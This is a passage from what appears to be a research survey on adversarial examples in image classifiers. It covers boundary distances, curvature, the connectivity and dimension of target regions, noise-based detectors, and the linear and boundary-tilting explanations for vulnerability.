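Paiton and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of distance. Their main comparison uses two ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10, one trained naturally and the other adversarially with perturbations of size 0.5. Both networks correctly classified all 100 test images, ten from each class. The search for perpendicular adversarial directions found the full 50 for every image on both networks.

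The table shows how many of the 100 images kept their correct label after a perturbation of the given $L_2$ length along the first, fifth and tenth directions. The counts come from accuracies in the paper's appendix, rescaled to the 100 images.

| $L_2$ length | Natural: 1st | 5th | 10th | Adversarial: 1st | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 83 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
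| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 72 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 19 |

The median distance to the boundary along the first direction is just above 0.1 for the naturally trained network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. For the naturally trained network, the boundary is still within 0.25 along the tenth direction for 89 of the 100 images. On both networks, the distance grows more slowly than the number of directions, and most of the increase comes in the first few directions. The perturbations become visible at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the naturally trained one.

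These results rule out a single flat boundary around an image. The first perturbation would be perpendicular to such a boundary, so no direction perpendicular to that perturbation would reach it. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, would not explain the results either. In a linear classifier with ten classes, a perturbation perpendicular to all nine normals does not change the correct class's logit relative to any other, so an exact search would find at most nine directions. In practice, the limits on pixel values and an imperfect search would allow some more, but probably at much greater distances. Finding the boundary nearby in fifty directions therefore shows that the logits' gradients turn considerably within a short distance of the image.

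Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within each subspace. The distance increased smoothly as the subspace grew and usually varied little between the axes. Less often, the boundary was much farther away between two axes than along either of them. In the adversarially trained network, the distances were larger and varied less between the axes relative to their size.

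Random subspaces behave very differently. By the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule, the nearest boundary point in a random 50-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10 images should be about 7.8 times as far away as the nearest point overall. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) supports a similar rule for attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Their success depends on the quantity

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

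where $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted $L_p$ norm. For $L_2$ the exponent is one half, as in the rule by Fawzi and colleagues, and for $L_\infty$ it is 1. A simple linear model gives the same formula. So the network behaves almost linearly in randomly chosen subspaces, even though a search can find 50 perpendicular directions in which a linear model would fail.

The measured distances to the boundary in directions between the axes are probably more uniform than the true distances. Paiton and colleagues kept a sampled direction only if its boundary point had valid pixel values. At least 40% of directions met this condition for the naturally trained network, and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. Distant boundary points are more likely to have invalid pixel values, so excluding those points lowers both the average distance and the spread of distances. The distances along the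 axes avoid this bias because the search for them enforced valid values, but they are still upper bounds, and each depends on the directions found earlier in the search.

The results change little with the architecture. A naturally trained WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network, gave nearly the same distances as the naturally trained ResNet-50. The adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 had larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, as expected from its greater resistance to attack. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the distances were much larger, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of images. Retraining on MNIST from five different random starting points changed the distances less than switching images did.

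### Curvature near adversarial examples

Paiton and colleagues needed useful second derivatives, so they trained new ResNet-50 networks with ELU, an activation function that resembles ReLU but curves smoothly below zero. This hardly changed accuracy. They measured curvature for 50 images, five from each class, using ten adversarial directions per image. They also measured boundary points between pairs of ordinary test images.

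Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. For the naturally trained network, their average tended to be negative near adversarial examples, as in the earlier results for LeNet and NiN. The boundary was flatter between two test images than between an image and its adversarial examples. Curvatures were also more extreme within subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces.

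The negative average curvatures are surprising given the distances. In the plane through an image and two equally near boundary points in perpendicular directions, the lines from the image to those points form two axes. If no boundary point in the plane is nearer, the boundary meets both axes at right angles, so it must turn 90 degrees towards the image between them. The measured points lie on the axes, where the boundary bends away from the image on average. The turn towards the image must therefore come from a few positively curved directions, sharper bends between the axes, or corners where the regions of two wrong classes meet. Curvature at isolated points is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

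Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, by a large amount in the adversarial subspaces and a smaller amount in random ones. Some of this flattening follows from the greater distance alone. Curvature is measured per unit of length, so enlarging the whole boundary around the image by a factor of seven would reduce every curvature to a seventh without changing the boundary's shape. The limit of $1/\rho$ on positive curvature would fall by the same factor. Comparing curvature multiplied by distance would separate a change of shape from a change of scale.

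The results on the WideResNet were largely consistent, but that check covered only 10 images and eight directions for each. Curvature was lower overall on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, though the adversarially trained network had more curvature within its adversarial subspaces. All these networks used ELU, so the curvature results may not carry over exactly to ReLU networks, whose bends are concentrated in creases.

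### How reliable are the earlier formulas?

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies computed curvature incorrectly. Those studies used the eigenvalues of $PHP/\|\nabla F\|$, where the matrix $P$ should remove the part of each vector that lies along the gradient. Paiton and colleagues tested this on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius.

One older version divides by the squared length of the gradient when constructing $P$, as a true projection requires. In all nine tests on spheres, its error was $1/(nr)$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $r$ the radius. In two dimensions with a radius of 0.1, its average error was 5, compared with a true curvature of 10. The error comes entirely from one extra eigenvalue of zero, which belongs to the gradient direction. The formula is correct without this eigenvalue, and including it makes almost no difference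 when there are 3,072 eigenvalues.

The version of $P$ that Fawzi and colleagues printed in 2017 leaves out the division by the squared length. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the true curvature is 0.1, its average error was about 150,000. Even this error would leave most of their result intact, because the faulty $P$ still leaves tangent vectors unchanged. The correct matrix is therefore a block within the faulty one, and by Cauchy's interlacing theorem each true curvature lies between two neighbouring computed values.

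The faulty formula could therefore distort the extreme values, but it could not make a strongly curved boundary appear flat in most directions. Averages are more vulnerable because one false value can dominate them. Paiton and colleagues concede that the earlier studies may have computed the right values for the cases they examined, and their own measurements also show negative averages.

The replacement formula, as printed, also has the wrong mixed second derivative in one of its terms. The spheres could not reveal this error because their mixed second derivatives are all zero. Paiton and colleagues suggest rotating the coordinates for numerical stability. The faulty term vanishes if the rotation places one axis along the gradient.

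### Which wrong classes are nearby?

Paiton and colleagues also recorded the wrong labels along the 50 adversarial directions of each image. They summarise the labels for each original class by their entropy,

$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of wrong class $j$. The entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same class, and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 2.20. The table shows five of the ten original classes and the average over all ten.

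| Original class | ResNet-50, natural | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, natural | WideResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Average of all ten | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

On ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight classes, all but bird and ship. On the WideResNet it raised the entropy for only six, and the entropy for cats, which had increased greatly on ResNet-50, decreased. With only ten images per class, the figures for single classes are unreliable. The small average increase appears on both networks and is better supported, but it is only a tendency.

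If the logarithms are natural, an average entropy of 1.52 corresponds to about 4.6 equally common wrong classes. So several target regions usually lie close to a CIFAR-10 image. Entropy does not measure the size of these regions, and a class that never appears along the 50 directions may be only slightly farther away.

### From the nearest boundary to a target region

Because the boundaries are mostly flat, the nearest wrong region is not a small round pocket. If it were a small ball of radius $R$, all its principal curvatures at the point nearest the image would be $-1/R$. With a radius of 0.1, LeNet and NiN would each show 3,071 curvatures of −10, but most of the curvatures are close to zero.

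A target region with a flat boundary near the image could still be a thin sheet or a small box, because both have flat faces. Principal curvatures describe only the front surface, not what lies behind it. Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used a different definition of curvature that does reflect thickness. They fit the largest possible ball against the boundary on each side and take 1 divided by the smaller radius. A flat sheet of thickness $w$ then has a curvature of at least $2/w$, although its principal curvatures are all zero. At a sharp corner, this curvature is infinite. The definition suits target regions well, but using it requires a search through the region, because derivatives at a single point are not enough.

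The untargeted searches also tend to end in the classes that are easiest to reach. On CIFAR-10, 50 directions reach a good share of the nine wrong classes. On ImageNet, they could reach at most 50 of the 999 wrong classes, and computing all 150,527 principal curvatures at a single point is impractical. The targeted searches on ImageNet traced sharp bends far from the original image, towards a class chosen in advance. These bends are therefore compatible with boundaries that are nearly flat in most directions next to a CIFAR-10 image.

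## Whether target regions are isolated pockets, how many there are and how large

A target region that appears as a small closed patch in a slice could be an isolated pocket or part of a much larger region. Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that adversarial examples form "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image would seldom find. On one of their digit-reading networks, Gaussian noise about five times as large as the average adversarial perturbation caused only 5% errors. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them.

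*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the comparison with rational numbers into a classifier. It labels a number "positive" if the number is a positive irrational or a negative rational. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier makes no errors on a random test set, but it misclassifies numbers arbitrarily close to every test number. The paper then raises the question of what mechanism could create such pockets in a neural network.

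No network can reproduce this example exactly, because a network's logits change continuously with the image. Suppose the target logit exceeds every other logit by at least 2 at some image, and no difference between two logits changes by more than 10 per unit of distance. Then every image within 0.2 of that image also gets the target label. A target region therefore contains a solid ball around each of its points, except where the target logit exactly ties with another for the highest. The size of the region and whether its parts connect still have to be measured.

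### Adding noise to an adversarial image

One way to gauge the size of a target region is to add random noise to an image inside it and check whether the label changes. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, did this for OverFeat, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They perturbed 25 photographs towards five target labels each, producing 125 adversarial images. They made another 125 for each of two digit classifiers, a convolutional network and a logistic regression, which has straight boundaries. They then added noise with a variance from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation, with 100 draws at each level.

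The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation to drive the images out of their target regions completely. Tabacof and Valle conclude that adversarial images are not isolated points, although the regions around the original images were much more stable. Results varied widely between images. On OverFeat, for most images, either all 100 noisy copies kept their label or all of them lost it. On the digits, the share of copies that kept their label changed more gradually from image to image.

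A flat boundary explains part of this pattern. If the input has $d$ coordinates, noise of length $s$ typically moves an image only about $s/\sqrt{d}$ along the boundary's normal. OverFeat's input has 146,523 coordinates, so noise as long as the perturbation moves the image towards or away from the boundary by about 1/383 of that length. If the adversarial image lies past the boundary by 1% of the perturbation's length, practically every noisy copy keeps the target label. Digit images have 784 coordinates, so the typical movement is 1/28 of the perturbation's length, and with the same 1% margin only about 61% of the copies would keep the target label.

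Keeping the target label under noise of this size is therefore weak evidence that the region is large. The cases where all 100 noisy copies lost the target label are more informative. If the boundary were flat, noise of any strength would leave at least half the copies on the target side, so the target region in those cases must be narrower than a half-space.

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, found that adding random noise to adversarial images often restored the correct label. They took one image of a zero and used three of Carlini and Wagner's attacks to perturb it towards each of the nine other digits. Around each of the 27 resulting images, they sampled 10,000 random points, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 within the valid range. For most of the 27 images, the network classified the majority of these points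 as zeros.

These attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, so their results lie almost on the boundary, and a flat boundary would send back about half the points. Only a slight bend is needed to send back more. Let $\bar\kappa$ be the average of the principal curvatures, negative if the boundary bends away from the original image, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. To second order, the share of points that stay in the target region is

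$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\kappa\, s \sqrt{d}\right).$$

The noise here has a length of about 4.8. With $d = 784$ and $\bar\kappa = -0.01$, about 25% of the points stay, and with $\bar\kappa = -0.03$ only about 2% do. An average curvature of −0.01 corresponds to a radius of 100, so the boundary would look straight in a slice. The slight tendency of boundaries to bend away from the image, which Fawzi and colleagues measured on other networks, could therefore be enough to explain the result.

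Cao and Gong built a defence on this observation, a classifier that labels many random points around an image and takes a majority vote. They then tried to defeat it by pushing adversarial images farther along the same direction. Doubling the perturbation raised the attack's success rate on digits to as much as 64%, which means many of the wrong regions must widen beyond the point where the perturbation enters them.

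### Cones and the detectors built on them

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) drew a similar conclusion in *The Odds are Odd*. They took planes that contained an image and its adversarial copy and extended in a random perpendicular direction, then averaged the probability of the correct class over many such directions. The adversarial image sat in a cone, with the correct class on both sides. The average shows the typical width of the misclassified region, but not the shape of any single target region.

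On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the adversarial images were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, farther than the original images, which averaged 0.27. Roth and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which can end well inside a wrong region. This probably explains why noise affected their images less than those of Cao and Gong. Noise raised the probability of the correct class faster than that of any other competing class, but on average the correct class never became the most probable.

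Their detector looks for this drift towards the correct class. For an image with label $y$, it measures how much noise $\eta$ raises the logit of each other class $z$ relative to that of $y$:

$$g_{y,z} = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big].$$

The detector rescales the value for each pair of classes. If the result is unusually large, the detector flags the image as adversarial and suggests $z$ as its correct label. It caught 94% to 99% of adversarial images on three CIFAR-10 networks and over 99% on five ImageNet networks, with a false alarm rate of at most 1.9%. When the attacker knew of the defence and optimised the perturbation over 100 noisy copies, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 71–81%.

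Stronger attacks followed, including one in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) that bypasses the test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attributes the test's weakness to the common misconception that peculiarities of images from standard attacks can be used to detect all adversarial examples. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the attack in *On Adaptive Attacks* used projected gradient descent with a specially designed objective.

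These attacks also weaken the geometric claim. If an attacker can find adversarial images that do not drift back toward the original class when noise is added, the cone describes only the places where standard attacks stop, and other parts of the same wrong region may have quite a different shape.

### Connected for any wrong label, or for one?

Noise explores only the surroundings of a single point. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* instead looks for many perpendicular perturbations of one image that all change its label. Its method relies on a simple fact about gradients. If $k$ perpendicular directions each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so $k \le 1/\alpha^2$. For a flat boundary at distance $\rho$, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ crosses it if its cosine with the normal exceeds $\rho/\epsilon$.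 The number of perpendicular directions that cross is therefore at most about

$$k \approx \left(\frac{\epsilon}{\rho}\right)^2.$$

For fully connected networks that read digits, with $\epsilon = 5$, the method found an average of 44.28 such directions on the network that supplied the gradients, and an average of 24.87 of them also fooled a second network. The paper's statement that adversarial examples form a contiguous space of about 25 dimensions comes from this second average. For two convolutional networks, the corresponding averages were 15.18 and 2.24.

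The figure of 25 depends on the permitted length of the perturbation. If a flat boundary lies at distance 1, the formula gives 25 directions for $\epsilon = 5$ and 100 for $\epsilon = 10$, although the region behind the boundary is the same 784-dimensional half-space. A length of 5 is also large, since it changes a typical pixel of a digit by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

There is stronger evidence that the regions are contiguous. Random perturbations of length 5 from the span of the directions fooled the first fully connected network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation and its reverse could not both cross it, so at most half of all combinations could succeed. The 99% rate means either that the sampled combinations had mostly positive weights or that the boundary curves around the image.

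All these perturbations were untargeted, as were those of Paiton and colleagues, who found boundaries in 50 perpendicular directions around CIFAR-10 images. A connected set of wrongly labelled points can still consist of many fragments with different labels. For example, a half-space could be divided into thin parallel layers labelled "three", "five" and "eight" in a repeating sequence, with every label wrong. Any two points in the half-space can be joined without leaving the wrong set, but the points labelled "three" lie in many separate layers.

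Fawzi and colleagues tested whether the region for a chosen label is connected in CaffeNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They took two images with the same label and looked for a path between them that stays inside the region. Their algorithm first checks the midpoint between the images. If the network gives it a different label, the algorithm looks for the smallest perturbation that brings it back into the region. It then tests the straight segments from each image to the corrected midpoint and repeats the procedure on any segment that leaves the region.

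The experiment had three parts, with 1,000 pairs of images in each. In one part, both images were ordinary photographs. In another, one of the images was a photograph of a different class, with a targeted perturbation that gave it the required label. In the third, one was a random image perturbed in the same way. The algorithm always found a path, and the paths were nearly straight. With no failures in 1,000 independent pairs, the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

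This is the most direct evidence against isolated target pockets. If a small perturbation makes CaffeNet label a photograph of a banana "puma", the perturbed image lies in the same connected region as real photographs of pumas. However, the evidence comes from one network, and the algorithm checks only sampled points along each segment, so it could miss a very thin gap.

The regions were connected but not convex. A randomly weighted average of two images from a class kept the label about 80% of the time, while averages of five or more usually lost it. In one illustration, the straight line between two images of a class crosses four other class regions, so a path that stays within the class has to bend around them.

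A target region that is connected in the whole space could still consist of several separate pieces within a small distance of an image. A horseshoe, for example, is connected, but a small ball can contain parts of both its arms without the bend that joins them. To test this, one could perturb the same photograph towards the same target in two different ways, then look for a path between the two resulting images that stays inside the target region and within the permitted distance of the photograph.

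### Random cuts of growing dimension

A random plane through an image usually misses the region of a chosen class, but a random flat subspace of more dimensions has a better chance. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used this to estimate the dimension of class regions. Two flat subspaces in general position meet if

$$d_{\text{cut}} + d_{\text{region}} \ge D,$$

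where $D$ is the dimension of the whole space. In ordinary three-dimensional space, for instance, a random line almost always misses another line, but a random plane meets it. If two is the smallest dimension of a cut that reliably meets an unknown object, the object has dimension $3 - 2 = 1$.

For a class region, the method starts from a training image $X_0$ of a different class and draws $d$ random perpendicular directions. An optimiser then searches the points

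$$X = X_0 + \theta_1 m_1 + \dots + \theta_d m_d$$

for the one with the highest probability of the chosen class. Fort and colleagues repeat this ten times for each value of $d$, fit a curve to the probabilities and read off the value $d^*$ at which it reaches 50%. The effective dimension of the region is then $D - d^*$. If a CIFAR-10 class needed cuts of 20 dimensions, for example, its effective dimension would be $3{,}072 - 20 = 3{,}052$. When the optimiser fails on a cut that does meet the region, the estimate comes out too low.

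A class region is not flat, so the method needs a broader definition of dimension. Let $S$ be the set of directions in which the region is visible from $X_0$, as points on a sphere of radius 1, and let $g$ be a random Gaussian vector. The effective dimension is the square of the Gaussian width,

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}_g \max_{x \in S}\, g \cdot x,$$

which for a flat subspace of $n$ dimensions gives about $n$. A theorem by the mathematician Yehoram Gordon states that a random cut will probably miss $S$ if $w(S)$ is well below $\sqrt{D - d}$. When half the cuts succeed, $w(S)$ must therefore be close to this value or above it. The theorem's constants are loose: for $d^* = 20$ they guarantee an effective dimension of only about 2,430, and the figure of 3,052 relies on the analogy with flat subspaces.

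For a ResNet with more than 90% test accuracy, the regions for all ten CIFAR-10 classes had effective dimensions above 3,000. The photographs vary much less, with about 98 directions accounting for 90% of the variance within a class. Most of a class region must therefore consist of images that look nothing like the photographs in the class.

The target regions of a linear classifier would also have an effective dimension close to the maximum. In the random linear model described earlier, more than half of the ten classes have an unbounded region in a typical two-dimensional slice. A $d^*$ of about 2, or an effective dimension of 3,070, would therefore be unsurprising even if the boundaries were straight.

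Changes in the dimension of class regions are more informative than its absolute value. A ResNet trained on randomly shuffled labels had regions of clearly lower dimension, while larger training sets and wider networks gave higher ones. Averaging the probabilities of several networks lowered the regions' dimension, and for small ensembles $d^*$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. If one network needs cuts of 20 dimensions, three together would need about 60. This fits the earlier description of an ensemble attack as a search for the intersection of several target regions, which is smaller than any one of them.

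Each search uses a label fixed in advance, so these results concern single target regions. But the search has no limit on distance, so a class region can have an effective dimension of 3,050 even if no small perturbation of the image reaches it.

### Many dimensions and almost no volume

High dimension is compatible with the old observation that random noise hardly ever finds a target region. Suppose a region consists of all 32×32 colour images for which 20 particular coordinates each lie within a band covering 1% of their range, while the other 3,052 coordinates are free. The region is convex, so any two of its points can be joined by a straight line that stays inside it. It extends fully in 3,052 directions, but its share of the cube of valid images is

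$$0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

Random sampling would never find the region, but an optimiser could, because it has only 20 numbers to adjust and gets feedback from each on whether it is getting closer. Liu and colleagues' target labels could lie in regions of this kind, since Gaussian noise never produced them but targeted searches always did.

Volume says little about thickness either. In 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 3% multiplies its volume by

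$$0.97^{3072} \approx 2 \times 10^{-41}.$$

The smaller ball takes up an even smaller fraction of the larger ball than the thin band does of the cube, yet it is almost as wide as the larger ball in every direction. A region that takes up a tiny fraction of the volume can therefore be either a thin sheet or a very thick ball.

The same holds for the share of directions. Viewed from an image, a round cone with an effective dimension of 3,052 has a half-angle of about 85 degrees, so it is nearly a half-space. Yet a random direction falls inside it only about four times in a million, because almost all directions are within a degree or two of perpendicular to the cone's axis.

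Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, define the adversarial volume of an image as the volume of all wrongly labelled points within a permitted distance, whatever the wrong label. They conclude that, for a given adversarial volume, adding noise to the input protects best if the wrong region is a thin filament, because a small random shift moves the input out of it, and worst if the region is a ball.

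On CIFAR-10, adding noise during both training and use raised accuracy under an $L_\infty$ attack from 0.2% to 25.5%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.5% to 68.5%. Against an attack designed for randomised defences, accuracy was 12.0%. The gain is consistent with thin regions but does not establish their shape, because training with noise also moves the boundaries.

### How many regions surround an image?

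Fort tried to count regions by measuring how many images a single perturbation can redirect at once. A multi-attack adds the same perturbation $P$ to images $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and the classifier must give each $X_i + P$ the target label chosen for it. He attacked an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224×224 pixels and targets drawn at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. After 200 optimisation steps, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160.

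His estimate of the number of regions rests on a simple model. Suppose $N$ small regions surround each image, with random labels and in unrelated positions. A perturbation that lands in some region around every image gives one image its target label with probability $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and all $n$ images their target labels with probability $(1/C)^n$. With $N$ regions to try, at least one success is likely if

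$$N \left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{n} \ge 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx C^{\,n}.$$

For $C = 1{,}000$ and $n = 100$, this gives $10^{300}$ regions around each image.

Multi-attacks can succeed with far fewer regions than the formula gives. For example, with two images and two classes, suppose the first image changes its label when the first coordinate of $P$ exceeds 1, and the second image when the second coordinate exceeds 1. All four combinations of labels across the images are possible, and the formula counts these as regions around each image, giving $N = 4$. But each image has only two regions around it, separated by a straight boundary.

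The same argument works at full scale. Suppose the logits are exactly linear around each image, with different gradients at different images. There are then at most 1,000 regions around each image, all of them convex. The 999 conditions for each target label become linear inequalities, and a perturbation has 150,528 coordinates to satisfy them with. If the gradient differences are linearly independent, a suitable perturbation exists for any choice of targets as long as

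$$999\,n \le 150{,}528,$$

which allows 150 images. For 150 images, the formula $C^n$ would give $10^{450}$ regions.

The limit of 150 is close to the 160 images that Fort attacked successfully, but this is probably a coincidence. The linear model predicts that the number of images grows with the square of the resolution, whereas in his experiments it seemed to grow only with the logarithm of the resolution. The perturbation in the linear model might also have to be so long that real logits would no longer be linear. Although the model describes real networks poorly, it shows that a successful multi-attack is no evidence for $10^{300}$ regions.

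The experiments also cover a wider neighbourhood than most studies of adversarial examples, because Fort's perturbations have $L_\infty$ norms that he describes as large compared with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. He notes that the optimiser may pick out the easier images when the batch is large. Multi-attacks worked as well on images of pure noise as on photographs, so what makes them possible is not specific to the neighbourhood of natural images.

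The count is also hard to reconcile with the paths that Fawzi and colleagues found. If every class region is connected, the whole space contains only 1,000 regions, one per class, and $N$ can only be the number of separate pieces of these regions within some distance of an image.

The plane he optimised to show a word and a tortoise is better evidence of complicated boundaries. He prescribed labels at 288 grid points around a picture of a biplane, so that the points labelled "laptop" spell "AGI", those labelled "turtle" outline the animal, and those labelled "daisy" fill the background. If the logits were linear, every class region in a plane would be convex, and no choice of plane could produce these letters and outlines. Real class regions must therefore have bends or gaps in some planes.

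Fort also optimised a single direction $P$ so that the classifier would label a picture of a bird "nematode" at $X + P$, $X + 2P$ and so on to $X + 60P$. The label also held between these points and continued to about $X + 160P$. In Liu and colleagues' plane, by contrast, every network's target region ended somewhere along the perturbation direction.

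## Explanations of why the boundary is close in some directions

Near an ordinary photograph, the decision boundary of a naturally trained network can be a fraction of a brightness level away in one direction and hundreds of times as far away in a random one. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to small changes adding up across many coordinates, others to where training places the boundary or to patterns in the data. Most of these explanations concern untargeted errors, so applying them to a chosen target class takes extra reasoning.

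### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, whose logit is the dot product of a weight vector $w$ and the image. If a perturbation moves each of the $n$ coordinates by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the logit rises by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon\,|w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a 224×224 colour image with $m = 0.01$ and a change of one brightness level per coordinate, the rise is

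$$\tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9,$$

which multiplies the odds of that class by about 365. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, they typically move the logit by only 0.015, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388. A flat boundary appears farther away by the same factor along a random line.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are nearly linear because designers favour components such as ReLU, which behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. Their main evidence is that a single step along the sign of the gradient usually causes a misclassification. On digit images, a step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ produced error rates of 99.9% in a classifier with no hidden layers and 89.4% in a deeper network. As they lengthened the step for one image of a 4, the logits changed almost linearly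 and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

The account could also explain why different networks agree on the wrong label. If they all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce, their target regions should lie in similar places. When a linear classifier and the deeper network both misclassified a perturbed digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The rate was only 54.3% for the deeper network and a classifier based on distances to stored centres.

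The linear account predicts that the region for a chosen class is wide unless third classes limit it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested chosen classes on a CIFAR-10 network, starting from random noise images. One gradient step towards "frog" or "truck" succeeded every time, but a step towards "airplane" succeeded only 24.7% of the time. The average over the ten classes was 75.3%. Without the step, the network labelled many noise images "frog" and none "truck", so a class that never appears by chance can be as easy to reach as the most common one. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the method to work less well with more classes, because a step towards one class is then more likely to raise the logit of another.

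### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the original logit also grows with the number of coordinates, so the change caused by the perturbation need not grow relative to it. They enlarged images of threes and sevens from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The $L_2$ norm of the perturbation that caused 99% of the digits to be misclassified grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's side length, so the change per pixel stayed nearly the same.

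This weakens only part of the linear account. The advantage of adversarial directions over random ones still grows with $\sqrt{n}$, as the sum predicts, but the sum does not explain why the adversarial distance itself is so small.

Linearity alone is not sufficient either. In another of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. Crossing its boundary means turning the right half from black through grey to white, which produces a genuine image of the other class.

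Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested how close to linear a network is near an image. Their algorithm finds every point on a line where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next, so it doesn't miss pieces as sampling could. Lines from an image to a copy perturbed by the fast gradient sign method crossed many pieces. In one comparison of naturally trained networks, these lines typically crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as random lines did, although in about a quarter of cases they crossed fewer.

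Crossing many pieces mattered because the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the central assumption of the linear account is false.

A linear approximation is more reliable for locating the nearest boundary than for locating a distant target region. The fast gradient sign method takes much longer steps than necessary, and DeepFool's success suggests that the approximation can be good up to the nearest boundary even if it is poor beyond it. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attack, which fits the near-linearity that Melamed and colleagues measured in such networks.

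### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Images in a dataset vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary can lean towards a direction of little variation without changing many labels, and that leaning this way brings it close to every image.

Suppose that the averages of two classes lie at −1 and 1 on a line, and that the images do not vary along a second, perpendicular direction. A boundary halfway between the averages and perpendicular to the line is at distance 1 from each average. Tilting the boundary about the midpoint by an angle $\delta$, towards the second direction, reduces this distance to $\cos\delta$. The distance is 0.17 at 80 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees, but no image's label changes.

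When the data vary only a little in the second direction, tilting the boundary changes few labels. Tanay and Griffin give an example with normally distributed data whose variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the main direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees brings it about six times closer to the average image but changes only 0.2% of the labels.

They observed such tilting in linear classifiers that distinguish threes from sevens by varying the regularisation, a penalty that discourages a close fit to individual training images. Under the strongest penalty, the boundary was only about 4 degrees from the one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. Under the weakest, the angle was about 83 degrees, and the perturbations looked like noise, as they do for deep networks. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. In an extreme case,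 they rescaled the data so that directions of tiny variance counted as much as any other. The boundary then lay about $10^{-18}$ from the images, while the test error was only 1.5%.

From these experiments, they suggest that adversarial examples of deep networks also come from overfitting to accidental patterns in the training set. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions of low variance.

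Overfitting is the weakest part of the explanation, because two networks that had fitted different accidental patterns in their training data should not share adversarial examples, yet many do. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that the directions in which networks are most vulnerable support nearly equal accuracy on training and test images. The accuracy gap that indicates overfitting appeared in less vulnerable directions.

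The tilting explanation can still hold despite this objection if a direction of low variance carries real information about the class. Tanay and Griffin allow for such cases, in which tilting both improves accuracy and brings the boundary closer to the data.

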